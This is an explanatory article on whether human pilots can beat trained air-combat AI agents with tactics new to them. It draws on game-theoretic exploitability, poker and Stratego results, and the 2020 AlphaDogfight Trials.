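# Do human pilots keep an edge over AI systems when tactics are new to the AI?

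## What it means for a pilot's tactic to be new to an AI system

An air-combat agent is a computer program that flies a real or simulated fighter aircraft and chooses its manoeuvres against an opponent. Researchers have worked on such programs since the 1950s. Older ones followed rules written by engineers, but recent ones learn their tactics by practising in simulators. In 2020 one of them beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. By September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range. The next step is combat beyond visual range (BVR), in which aircraft use radar and missiles and the pilots are too far apart to see each other. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026 that the Swedish manufacturer Saab had flown its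 agents in BVR scenarios on an operational fighter, the Gripen E, after millions of simulated flight hours. In July DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced flights of an AI-controlled F-16, and its programme manager acknowledged that many hard questions remain about how such agents will perform in the confusion and difficulties of real combat. One of those questions is whether a human pilot can beat an agent by doing something that was not in its training.

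Suppose a pilot fires a missile at one of these agents from much too far away to hit it. None of the agent's simulated opponents ever fired from that range, because the missile would have been wasted. The agent might turn away to defend itself, as it did after every earlier launch, giving the pilot time to close in for a shot that can hit. Or it might fly straight on and face an opponent with one missile fewer. The agent's millions of practice fights are not enough to predict which it will do, because of how developers make such agents.

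### How an agent learns to fight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail how one agent, a Lockheed Martin entry in the 2020 contest, was made. The work starts with a simulator, in this case a flight model of the F-16. The agent receives the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and sets the control surfaces and throttle fifty times per simulated second. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. This agent's policy consists of four neural networks. Three control the aircraft in different styles, and the fourth selects among them ten times a second.

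The policy also needs a score to improve on. The simulator counts damage whenever the opponent is in a narrow cone ahead of the aircraft's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second is (3000 − *d*)/2500, which falls from 1 at the near edge to 0 at the far edge. An untrained policy almost never gets an opponent into that cone, so damage alone would give it nothing to learn from. The team therefore added smaller rewards for pointing at the opponent and for getting behind its tail, and penalties for flying too low. *Reinforcement learning* then adjusts the networks by trial and reward over a great many fights, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

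The Lockheed Martin agent first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team brought in harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent. Practice against one's own current or earlier copies is called *self-play*. The agent also fought thirty other opponents, and those that gave it trouble came up more often. Training one of the three flying styles took up to a month. The *training distribution* is the set of opponents, starting positions and physical conditions that occur in training, together with how often each occurs. When the developers stop the learning and put the agent to use, it has a *frozen policy*, meaning that the way it responds to a given situation no longer changes.

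A neural network returns an action for any input. Rewards have shaped that action in situations that came up often during training. In a situation that came up rarely or never, which engineers call *out of distribution*, the action is a by-product of adjustments made for other situations. The action may still be sensible, but nobody has checked whether it is.

An AI system can also perform very badly in a situation it never met in training. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points by tracing line segments. They then started it from its usual position with one segment already filled in, which could never happen in training and, if anything, put the agent nearer to finishing the level. It collected roughly a tenth of its usual reward. That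 agent had practised from a single fixed start, whereas the Lockheed Martin team varied its starting positions widely, so the size of the drop is not a reliable guide to how fighter agents would perform. But very small differences can also take a dogfight into unfamiliar situations. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, run on a different model of graphics processor, gave outputs that differed by around a millionth, and that these differences, compounding fifty times a second, sometimes turned a win into a loss. To address this, the team trained with rounded numbers.

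Training also helps a policy in situations that the training did not include. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation: a policy that has seen the right move only against one background colour may come to depend on the colour, and more varied training makes this dependence less likely. Researchers therefore need to measure case by case how far a policy's competence extends beyond its training.

### Three kinds of novelty

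Whether a tactic is new depends on who faces it. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) defines novelty by the dissimilarity between the world and an agent's experience, and *NovelGym* (2024) concludes that any comparison of how two agents handle novelty has to control for what each has met before. A tactic that instructors have taught for decades can therefore be new to an AI system. An AI system's tactics can also be new to a human pilot, as some were in the 2020 match. The agent took head-on gunshots, which pilot training bans because of the risk of collision, as CNAS's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) points out.

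Not everything new is important. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) imagine an agent that meets a missile with a range of 51 km when its model of the world sets the maximum at 50 km. This is technically a novelty, but in practice it is a nuisance. They propose testing agents with missile ranges drawn from normal distributions centred on 50, 55 and 60 km, as easy, medium and hard versions of the same change. Their work is part of SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme on AI systems in unfamiliar situations. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme treats something as novel if it violates the assumptions in an agent's model of other agents, the environment or how they interact.

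Chadwick and colleagues sort novelty into eight levels, but three broader kinds are enough for air combat. Their example includes a case of each. In it, an AI-flown fighter has to destroy an ammunition store defended by two surface-to-air missile launchers.

The opponent may follow an unfamiliar strategy. For example, one of the launchers may turn out to be a decoy. The fighter's handling and sensors are unchanged, and only the enemy's behaviour differs from anything in training. The pilot's early missile is another example.

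Physical or sensor conditions may change. In an illustrative example with no measurements behind it, the launchers receive longer-range missiles, and the agent does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft to be shot down. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) tested a change of airframe. A policy trained only on the F-16 won 45.5% of its fights on average when it was put into four other aircraft without retraining. However, Sun and Tan had already adapted the flight controller to each aircraft, so human engineers had dealt with part of the novelty beforehand.

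The evidence on sensors has changed quickly. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed real-world sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries as missing from the X-62A, the US Air Force's experimental AI-flown F-16. By April 2026, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*, an agent on that aircraft was using live infrared data and completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 in eight flights. That fills the gap on sensors, but the T-38 was a target rather than an opponent trying to win. Saab and the German company Helsing had approached the same problem differently in June 2025. They varied the starting distances, speeds and angles in a flight against a real Gripen D, and even removed the agent's command-and-control data, according to DefenseMirror's *Saab Tests AI Co-Pilot in Gripen Fighter Jet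 for First Time*.

Finally, the rules or goals may change. For example, commanders may permit firing only within a certain period, or the launchers' crews may receive orders to hunt the fighter instead of guarding the store. A pilot hears about a new rule of engagement in the briefing, but a policy that learned from one fixed reward can't take in such an order unless its developers built a way for it to do so.

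These kinds of novelty overlap in practice. A pilot who dives into cloud to spoil an infrared sensor, for example, is using a tactic to create a sensor problem. But an agent that handles one kind well can still fail against another, and human inventiveness is most directly relevant to unfamiliar strategy.

### Three meanings of an edge

A pilot has an edge in the plainest sense if the new tactic beats the AI system in the pilot's first fight against it. The tactic has to work before that fight ends, without rehearsal.

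Finding a weakness that can be used again and again is a different achievement, because the search may take many attempts. Suppose each new idea has a 5% chance of exposing a flaw in a frozen policy, independently of the others. The first idea will probably fail, but over fifty ideas the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A player of computer games can keep trying after each failure, but a pilot in combat may not survive the first one unless someone else has done the searching beforehand. In game theory, a fixed policy's exploitability measures how much such a search can gain against it.

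A player who can repeatedly exploit an opponent's weakness isn't necessarily the better player. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) cites research in Go on *adversarial policies*, agents trained only to beat one particular opponent. The agents won more than 77% of their games against programs of the kind that outplays human champions, but the agents lose to ordinary amateurs.

The third thing people mean is recovery, where one side gets back into the fight after something goes wrong. Hardly anyone has tested this with pilots and agents side by side. The nearest recent evidence concerns small drones whose control commands an attacker tampers with. *ASGARD* (2026) compares two learned defences that were trained only against interference with pitch and then tested against interference with roll, thrust and gain. The defence also named ASGARD completed 77% of its missions and crashed in 7%. The other, ARMOR, completed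 49% and crashed in 35%, and it crashed 81% of the time under attacks on roll. Since both had trained on the same kind of attack, the ability to recover depended on the design as well as on what the training contained. These results don't show whether a human would have coped better, or whether a clever opponent could bring the same drone down every time.

Win rates alone can't show how well an AI handles new tactics, because it may win by reacting faster, aiming better, withstanding accelerations that exhaust a person, or receiving information that no pilot has. In the 2020 match, Aviation Week's *DARPA* noted, the agent had perfect data on both aircraft and used them for very fine aiming. The pilot sat in a chair and was spared the strain of hard turns, which would have put him at a disadvantage in a real cockpit.

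A win rate also depends on the opponent. One version of the Lockheed Martin agent won 58 and lost 15 of a hundred fights against an earlier version, but won only 38 and lost 26 against an opponent that shot more cautiously. To isolate the effect of novelty, a tester would have to keep the pilot, the aircraft and the information the same and vary only whether the agent's training had included the tactic. If an agent won 95% of such fights when the tactic was familiar and 80% when it was new, novelty would lower its win rate by 15 percentage points, but the pilot would still lose four out of five fights with the new tactic.

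A tactic that is new to an AI system may stop working once developers retrain the system. If the policy is frozen, a tactic that beats it once should keep working, including against every other aircraft that carries the same policy. Once developers have added the tactic to the training, it may work against none of them. Aviation Week describes a small example from 2020. Heron Systems, the company behind the winning agent, had found in earlier rounds that its agents dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, and it trained them to stop before the final. In the last fight the pilot took the combat down to that altitude, and the agent stayed above it. The pilot changed his tactics between fights and the agent could not learn during the event, but its developers had already fixed this weakness. Over a longer contest, the outcome depends on whether pilots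 find new weaknesses faster than developers fix the old ones. A pilot can change tactics in minutes, while a new round of training may take weeks.

### Two starting positions

People who expect human pilots to keep an edge point to their general knowledge. A pilot who has never seen a certain manoeuvre still knows that missiles lose speed, that fuel runs out and that the other crew wants to get home, and can use this to work out a response. In Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz argue that AI systems lack the general-purpose reasoning that lets people move between tasks. The roundtable's examples were AlphaGo and IBM's Watson, so it is better evidence that people hold this view than of what current systems can do.

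War offers better examples of how people handle new tactics. Chadwick and colleagues recount that in 1999 Serbian air defences forced NATO aircraft to fly higher than planned and unexpectedly fired missiles under radar emission control, so the allies had to work out responses during the campaign. They add that military personnel have trained for a vast array of "what if" cases, so some of what looks like improvisation comes from a large training distribution of their own.

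The opposing view is that enough varied practice leaves little that is new, because most surprises recombine familiar pieces. Heron trained its agent against a league of 102 others with different rewards, controls and networks, and its lead developer credited that league for the agent's robustness against every opponent it met, including the human. BVR researchers now use a similar approach. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) draws opponents from a pool that changes during training. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026), a video-game agent did well against enemies it had never trained on and stayed competitive against two at once, though with a lower win rate. Unlike enemies in a game, however, a pilot would study the agent and look for what it handles worst. The disagreement is therefore about how many of a capable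 pilot's possible tactics a large and varied training run would miss, and whether the pilot can deliberately find them in the few minutes a fight lasts.

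## What game theory says about surprising a trained opponent

Game theory sets an exact limit on how much a pilot can gain on average against a frozen policy, even with tactics that nobody has invented yet. The clearest results are for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side wins whatever the other loses.

### The worst possible opponent

In a finite game of this kind, each side has a strategy that guarantees it a certain average score however the other side plays. That score is the *value* of the game. Two such strategies together form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against one given, fixed opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define *exploitability* as the amount by which a policy falls short of the value when it meets its best response:

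exploitability of π = v − u(π, best response to π)

Here π is the policy, v is the value of the game and u is the policy's average score. If the two sides start from different positions, as in chess, the definition averages the shortfall over both positions.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value of the game is 0. If an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock gains 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors gains 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Any mixture of the three gains an average of these numbers, so no strategy gains more than always playing paper, and the agent's exploitability is 0.25. If the agent instead plays each option a third of the time, every reply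 wins a third of the rounds and loses a third. The agent's exploitability is then 0, and no pattern, bluff or sudden change of style will gain anything on average.

The equal mix still loses one round in three, so a single successful surprise is no evidence that an agent has a weakness. Timbers and colleagues point out that the equal mix only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, although that opponent is very easy to beat. An agent can therefore be safe against surprises but poor at exploiting mistakes.

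Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as one that resigns every game, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the winning line.

### How self-play can go round in circles

The obvious way to train an agent for such a game is self-play. Suppose the agent starts by always playing rock. Training against that version teaches it to play paper, training against paper teaches it scissors, and training against scissors brings it back to rock. The exploitability stays at 1, the maximum, because an opponent who knows the current version can win every round. The agent still seems to improve, because each version beats the one before it every time.

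Cycles like this can arise when players act simultaneously or hide information from each other, and both happen in air combat. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that plain self-play can produce policies that are as exploitable as possible in such games. Letting the policy choose at random isn't enough to prevent this, because the learning generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically.

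*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, trains each new strategy against the average of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors it might go as follows:

1. The agent starts with rock, and the best response is paper.
2. The record is now half rock and half paper. Paper is still the best response, since it beats one and ties with the other.
3. With one rock and two papers on record, scissors does as well as paper. Suppose the agent switches to scissors. It then remains a best response for two more rounds.
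4. After six rounds the record holds one rock, two papers and three scissors.

A player who draws at random from that record has an exploitability of 1/6, down from 1 at the start, and the figure approaches zero as the rounds continue. Only this random mixture is protected, because the newest strategy is still a single predictable move. Developers therefore have to keep the old versions and pick one at random before each game, or train a network to imitate the mixture.

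*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to neural networks with a method called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). Developers keep a collection of policies for each side, play them against one another and record the average scores in a table. They use the table to calculate a mixture of opponents, train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture, add that policy to the collection and repeat the process. If the mixture gives every earlier policy equal weight, this is fictitious play. If the mixture is an equilibrium of the game described by the table, it is an older method called *double oracle*. League training is a related method.

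The team also showed that an opponent can be new to an agent even when both were trained the same way. They trained pairs of agents to tag each other with light beams on a map that each could only partly see, then paired agents from separate training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers. The pair's combined score fell by 34% on the smallest map and by 72% on the hardest. Training with a faster, approximate form of PSRO reduced the drops to 5.5% and 15%. So the original agents had learned habits that suited their training partners, and practising against a mixture of opponents prevented most of the loss.

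In two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play and double oracle provably reduce exploitability to zero if each new strategy is a true best response and the process runs long enough. Double oracle can take a very long time because, in the worst case, it has to find every strategy in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. With neural networks, each step is a full reinforcement learning problem, and the solution is only approximate.

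Newer measurements suggest that averaging over past opponents may not be the best remedy. Rudolph and colleagues calculated exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, PSRO and a fictitious-play method did not outperform carefully tuned ordinary self-play. The tuned methods reward the policy for staying unpredictable and limit how far each update can move it, which damps the cycles. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are similar and that they tested only the original version of PSRO, which now has dozens of variants. Still, they list aerial combat among the fields where researchers use the more elaborate methods, so fighter developers have a reason to run the comparison.

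### The spinning top

Rock-paper-scissors is *non-transitive*: paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock. In a fully transitive game, players can be ranked so that each one beats everyone below. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people like to play combine the two in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to lose to everybody and few ways to hold one's own against everybody. An unfamiliar style can decide a game between equals in the broad middle, but skill matters more near the upper tip.

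The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. The proof uses strategies that no person would play. Both sides first place stones that spell out an identification number, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table.

To test whether the shape also occurs in more normal play, the team built about 1,000 agents per game from standard search programs, varying how far ahead they looked and including some that tried to lose. They found the strategies an equilibrium would use, set those aside as the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. The middle layers were the widest. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 recorded games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform.

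The shape also affects training. When Czarnecki and colleagues trained against a small population of opponents, learning went in cycles. Above a certain population size, it reached the strongest strategy in almost every game. That size depends on how many styles exist at the agent's level, which nobody can work out in advance for a large game.

If air combat has this shape, a very strong agent should have few rivals that beat it by style alone. But not every game has it. In Blotto, a model of two commanders dividing their troops among several battlefields, the number of strategies a player must mix keeps growing as skill increases. Czarnecki and colleagues did not test air combat, but a BVR fight is like Blotto in that each side gains by hiding where and when it will commit its missiles, so a narrow tip can't be assumed. Even with a narrow tip, an opponent built to beat one particular agent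 could still win, as has happened to champion-level Go programs.

### Where the guarantee stops

An exact solution has zero exploitability, but a network trained for a limited time only approximates one, and ordinary matches can hide how poor the approximation is. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a miniature version with six cards. The agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random. Yet a nearly perfect opponent won only 30% as much against it as a best response would have.

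In large games nobody can calculate the best response, so testers train an agent to beat a frozen policy and see how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on how much the policy can lose, because a better attacker might win more. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that the policy has no weaknesses. In chess, the attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained learned to beat an early version of their program but made no progress against later ones. They think this was because the attacker never won a game, so it had no wins to learn from. A human who improvises against a much stronger agent may also have no wins to learn from.

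The guarantee also requires two sides with strictly opposed interests. With three or more players, an equilibrium no longer protects anyone in the same way, since two players can change their play together at the expense of the third. Lanctot and colleagues warn that double oracle can then fit to one equilibrium, which doesn't help if the other players are following a different one. Two formations under separate commands still make a two-sided fight, but their interests aren't strictly opposed, since both crews would rather go home than shoot each other down. Developers can make the simulated fight zero-sum by scoring a mutual kill as a draw, but this doesn't change what real crews want.

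Low exploitability applies only to the game that was solved. If real missiles fly further than simulated ones, or if a pilot can do something the simulator does not allow, the opponent has options the calculation left out. This is hard to measure with aircraft, but poker researchers have measured something very similar.

### Poker

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that a program called Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015. The calculation took more than 900 processor-years, and the strategy fills 11 terabytes. A human can still win hands against Cepheus, but inventive play can gain them almost nothing over a long match.

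No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips, so the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The leading programs of 2016 therefore solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they treated any other bet as the closest allowed size.

Lisý and Bowling built an opponent to beat such poker programs. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold and updates these after every action. It then chooses the bet that would earn most if nobody raised again. This method is crude because it looks only one action ahead, but each of the four competition programs they tested lost more than 3.18 big blinds a hand to it (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). Folding every hand would have lost only 0.75. The three best programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 0.024 big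 blinds a hand of one another in their matches, so the results did not reveal weaknesses more than a hundred times larger. The test included two of those three programs, but not the winner. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but Act1 lost the least to the purpose-built opponent.

Another program in the same study comes closest to the case of a pilot with an unexpected tactic. It distinguished every possible hand, so grouping hands could not have caused any weakness. But it had prepared only for folding, calling, betting the size of the pot, or betting everything. Against an opponent limited to those four actions, it was close to unbeatable, with an exploitability of 0.09 big blinds a hand. When the purpose-built opponent could choose from 56 bet sizes, all allowed in the full game, it won 2.4 big blinds a hand from the program, about 27 times as much.

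However, the purpose-built opponent could look up at every turn how the program would have acted with each possible hand, which no human player can do. A pilot meeting an enemy agent has no such access either, unless someone has captured a copy of the policy or recorded a great many fights. The program suffered these losses against a search that had this information, and a person improvising at the table would probably win far less.

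Human champions had not found a dependable answer to the best poker programs by 2017, when Libratus outplayed top professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it won partly with aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which were not part of top-level play at the time. In that match, the program surprised the humans. The win does not measure Libratus's exploitability, and the game is too large to calculate it exactly.

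### Stratego

The best recent test of people trying to find a weakness in a trained agent comes from Stratego, a board wargame. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, which made methods that had worked in poker impractical. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained an agent called Ataraxos by self-play for a few thousand dollars. They used the same kind of damping as Rudolph and colleagues, with strong pressure to stay unpredictable at first and less later. When they reduced that pressure too fast, the agent often became easy to exploit.

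The Stratego agent Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. The conditions favoured a search for weaknesses. Niemeijer knew the agent would not adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games, and earned extra money for every win or draw. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

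In Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, Niemeijer had longer to learn. He first played 50 games against a version of the agent that chose its moves without looking ahead, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 more against the full agent, which used the same opening arrangements and had a similar style, winning 14, losing 31 and drawing 5. The extra experience did not make up for the stronger opponent, but we can't tell how much he had learned because the opponent changed.

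DeepMind's DeepNash, an earlier Stratego agent, shows why match conditions matter. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on a public website. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival system, note that its opponents there were well below the top level and did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

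Ataraxos also had to play well against people, who do not play as it does. Before each move, it estimates what the hidden pieces are and simulates how the game might continue, using its own policy for both sides. Sokota and colleagues limited how far this search could move the agent from its trained policy. When they removed the main limit, its rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it reached without search, because the search had found moves that worked only against an opponent that played like Ataraxos.

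A similar result comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players move at the same time and see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that a self-play agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The agent lost about a quarter of its games against the first player, but even a perfect player loses some games when information is hidden, so those losses don't necessarily mean the agent has a flaw.

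### From match results to a worst case

None of these Stratego and Generals.io matches measured exploitability. They show that very good players, some with time and money to help them, did not find a winning method. A purpose-built opponent might still find one, as happened with the poker programs. Beating every human so far is evidence about the tactics those humans tried, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on what a different tactic could gain.

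A low exploitability would limit how much a pilot could gain by surprising an air-combat agent. Suppose the agent had an exploitability of 0.02 in an evenly matched fight, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. Even with tactics new to the agent, a pilot could expect at best 51 wins and 49 losses in a hundred decisive fights. If exploitability were zero, a pilot with new tactics could still win individual fights by surprise, but would do no better on average than one who played the standard equilibrium strategy. Theory does not give the actual figure for a trained fighter agent.

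## AI agents against fighter pilots in simulators and in flight

Fights between pilots and trained agents are the most direct evidence of how much a new tactic helps, although the organizers of the fights described here mostly had other questions. The best-documented fight took place in August 2020, at the end of the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA ran this competition to find out whether engineers could teach an algorithm to dogfight at all, and to attract companies that did not usually work for the Pentagon.

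### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that hosted the AlphaDogfight Trials, lists eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSys Science, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The laboratory also built the simulator and a set of practice opponents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents ranging from "Zombie", which flew straight and level, to "AlphaMav0", which had learned by self-play. The teams received practice opponents before the first event, in November 2019, and trained against them as the laboratory improved them. By the final, the agents had already faced much of the opposition. Human pilots were harder to prepare for because the teams could not copy them into the simulator for thousands of practice fights.

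Both sides flew the same simulated F-16, armed only with a forward-firing gun. An aircraft lost if gun damage used up its health or if it went below 1,000 feet, and a fight that reached five minutes was a draw. Pope and colleagues, who built the Lockheed Martin agent, report that the simulator's perfect data included the opponent's rate of rotation and remaining health. The rules barred agents from learning during the tournament, according to *AI Versus Ace*, a news item from the following week.

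Heron Systems, a company of 30 people, used reinforcement learning alone. Some rivals combined it with hand-written expert rules, as Heron's developers explained in The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*. Ben Bell, a senior engineer at Heron, told Aviation Today (2020) that the agent moved the controls about ten times a second, while most competitors seemed to move them about fifty times. He thought the slower rate helped because the agent had to commit to a path that would keep the opponent in front of its gun for the next few seconds. Heron also reviewed replays of the agent's flights with a subcontractor to find faults, much as pilots do after a training mission, according to Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*.

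On 20 August the four best teams met in a knockout, with 20 fights per match. Heron's agent beat Aurora's 17–2 and then Lockheed Martin's 16–4, losing six of its 40 fights against other agents that day.

The agent then fought a pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. He wore a virtual-reality headset whose display the organisers had designed to give him the same information as the agent, including the opponent's distance and closing speed. The agent won all five fights, which started from neutral positions at various altitudes. Banger did not score a hit, according to Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*. Pope and colleagues report that the second-placed Lockheed Martin agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

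### Aim and head-on attacks

DeMay and colleagues put Heron's result down to quick kills at the merge, the moment when two aircraft that have been flying towards each other pass. The damage rule described earlier, (3000 − *d*)/2500 per second at a distance of *d* feet, explains why one pass could be enough. If the aircraft close at a steady *v* feet per second, an attacker that stays on target for the whole approach does this much damage:

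total damage = (1/*v*) × ∫ (3000 − *d*)/2500 d*d*, from 500 to 3000, = 1250/*v*

At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, or about 850 miles an hour, the approach lasts two seconds and the damage totals 1, which destroys the target if an undamaged aircraft has a health of 1. The attacker has to keep its nose within one degree of the target throughout, which allows an error of 52 feet at the start of the approach and 9 feet at the end.

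The agent did this from exact coordinates, while Banger had to do it by eye and hand. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the adversary is doing. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the other aircraft's lift, which show where it will turn next. The simulator gave the agent the opponent's roll angle and roll rate as numbers. Aviation Today reported that a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast called the agent's aiming "superhuman" but warned that the simulation was far from real F-16 combat training.

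Much depended on those few seconds in the match between the two best agents. Lockheed Martin's agent took 7% more shots than Heron's, but from further away, so each did less damage. It tended to break off inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, while Heron's kept closing in. The stretch from 800 to 500 feet is 12% of the approach, but by the formula above it yields 23% of the damage.

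Pope and colleagues suspect that their training caused this habit. To give the networks more practice at shooting, they had multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten, and they never gave the policy information about the opponent's remaining health. The agent had learned to be patient in fights that were longer than those in the contest. This mismatch made it lose fights even though no human was devising tactics against it. They add that whenever their agent survived the first exchange with Heron's, it could generally gain the better position and keep it. Heron's agent was therefore probably weaker in a long fight than at the merge.

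Human pilots had little preparation for a contest of head-on gunfire. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) team described such shots as difficult and not typical of fighter pilots. It also suggested that the result might have been different outside virtual reality, in which pilots don't usually train. Training rules forbid these attacks, as CNAS noted, but an enemy would not have to follow them. The agent would fly into a merge if it estimated a 51% chance of a kill, Bell told Sandboxx News, but a pilot whose life was at risk would want better odds.

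Some conditions favoured Banger. He didn't feel the strain of hard turns, and the agent had to stay within limits that a human in an F-16 could withstand, according to DIGIT. But the agent's accuracy and head-on attacks account for most of the score. In the first four fights, it was mainly Banger who was surprised.

### The fifth fight

Banger began with tactics close to the standard F-16 manoeuvres. In the fifth fight he turned hard out of the plane in which the two aircraft were manoeuvring, so that the agent had to swing its nose in another direction to aim at him, and he used further hard turns to put distance between them. He survived the early passes, and the fight went down to the minimum altitude. The agent still won, and Banger had not hit it in any of the five fights. DIGIT reports that he lasted longer in each successive fight, but DeMay and colleagues say he survived the early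 passes only in the last.

Banger worked out in four short fights what was getting him shot down, then found a way to avoid it for a while. He also moved the fight to where Heron's agent was probably weaker, judging by Lockheed Martin's experience. The agent could not have adapted like this because its policy was frozen. But Banger's new tactic did not win the fight, so it did not give him an edge in the plainest sense.

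Five fights are too few to tell how good his idea was. If Banger had a 15% chance of winning each fight against Heron's agent, as its AI rivals did that day, he would still have lost all five 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). Even a pilot with a 45% chance in each fight would lose all five about once in twenty matches. Banger never scored a hit, which suggests that his chances were well below 45%, but we can't tell how far below.

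The evidence about the changed tactic is even weaker, because the pilot tried it only once. If a tactic wins one fight in five, it takes 14 fights to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a win. We also don't know whether the tactic, out-of-plane turns, was new to the agent. Some of the 102 opponents in Heron's league may have used it, in which case the fifth fight tested the agent against a new opponent using a tactic it had already seen.

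### A tactic that worked for one session

An agent that keeps learning is a harder opponent for an inventive pilot, because each successful tactic can become training data. In June 2021 the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, described such a case, which TWZ's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* retells from the state-run Global Times. Fang Guoyu, a group leader in an air force brigade, at first easily beat an AI opponent in the simulator. The agent improved with data from each session. Fang then worked out new tactics and won by a small margin, but in the next session the agent used the same tactics to beat him. Tate's *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training* reports that Fang had won an air combat assessment exercise, so the newspaper was presenting him as one of the better pilots.

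The story comes entirely from Chinese state media, and outsiders have not verified it. Schneier on Security's *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets* (2021) says that observers outside China advised caution about such reports but found the abilities described plausible. Even if the story is accurate, a win followed by a loss is weak evidence, because two evenly matched opponents would produce that sequence a quarter of the time. We also can't tell from the story whether Fang's tactics would have worked a second time. An agent that has learned to use a tactic may not have learned to defend against it, although self-play would tend to teach both.

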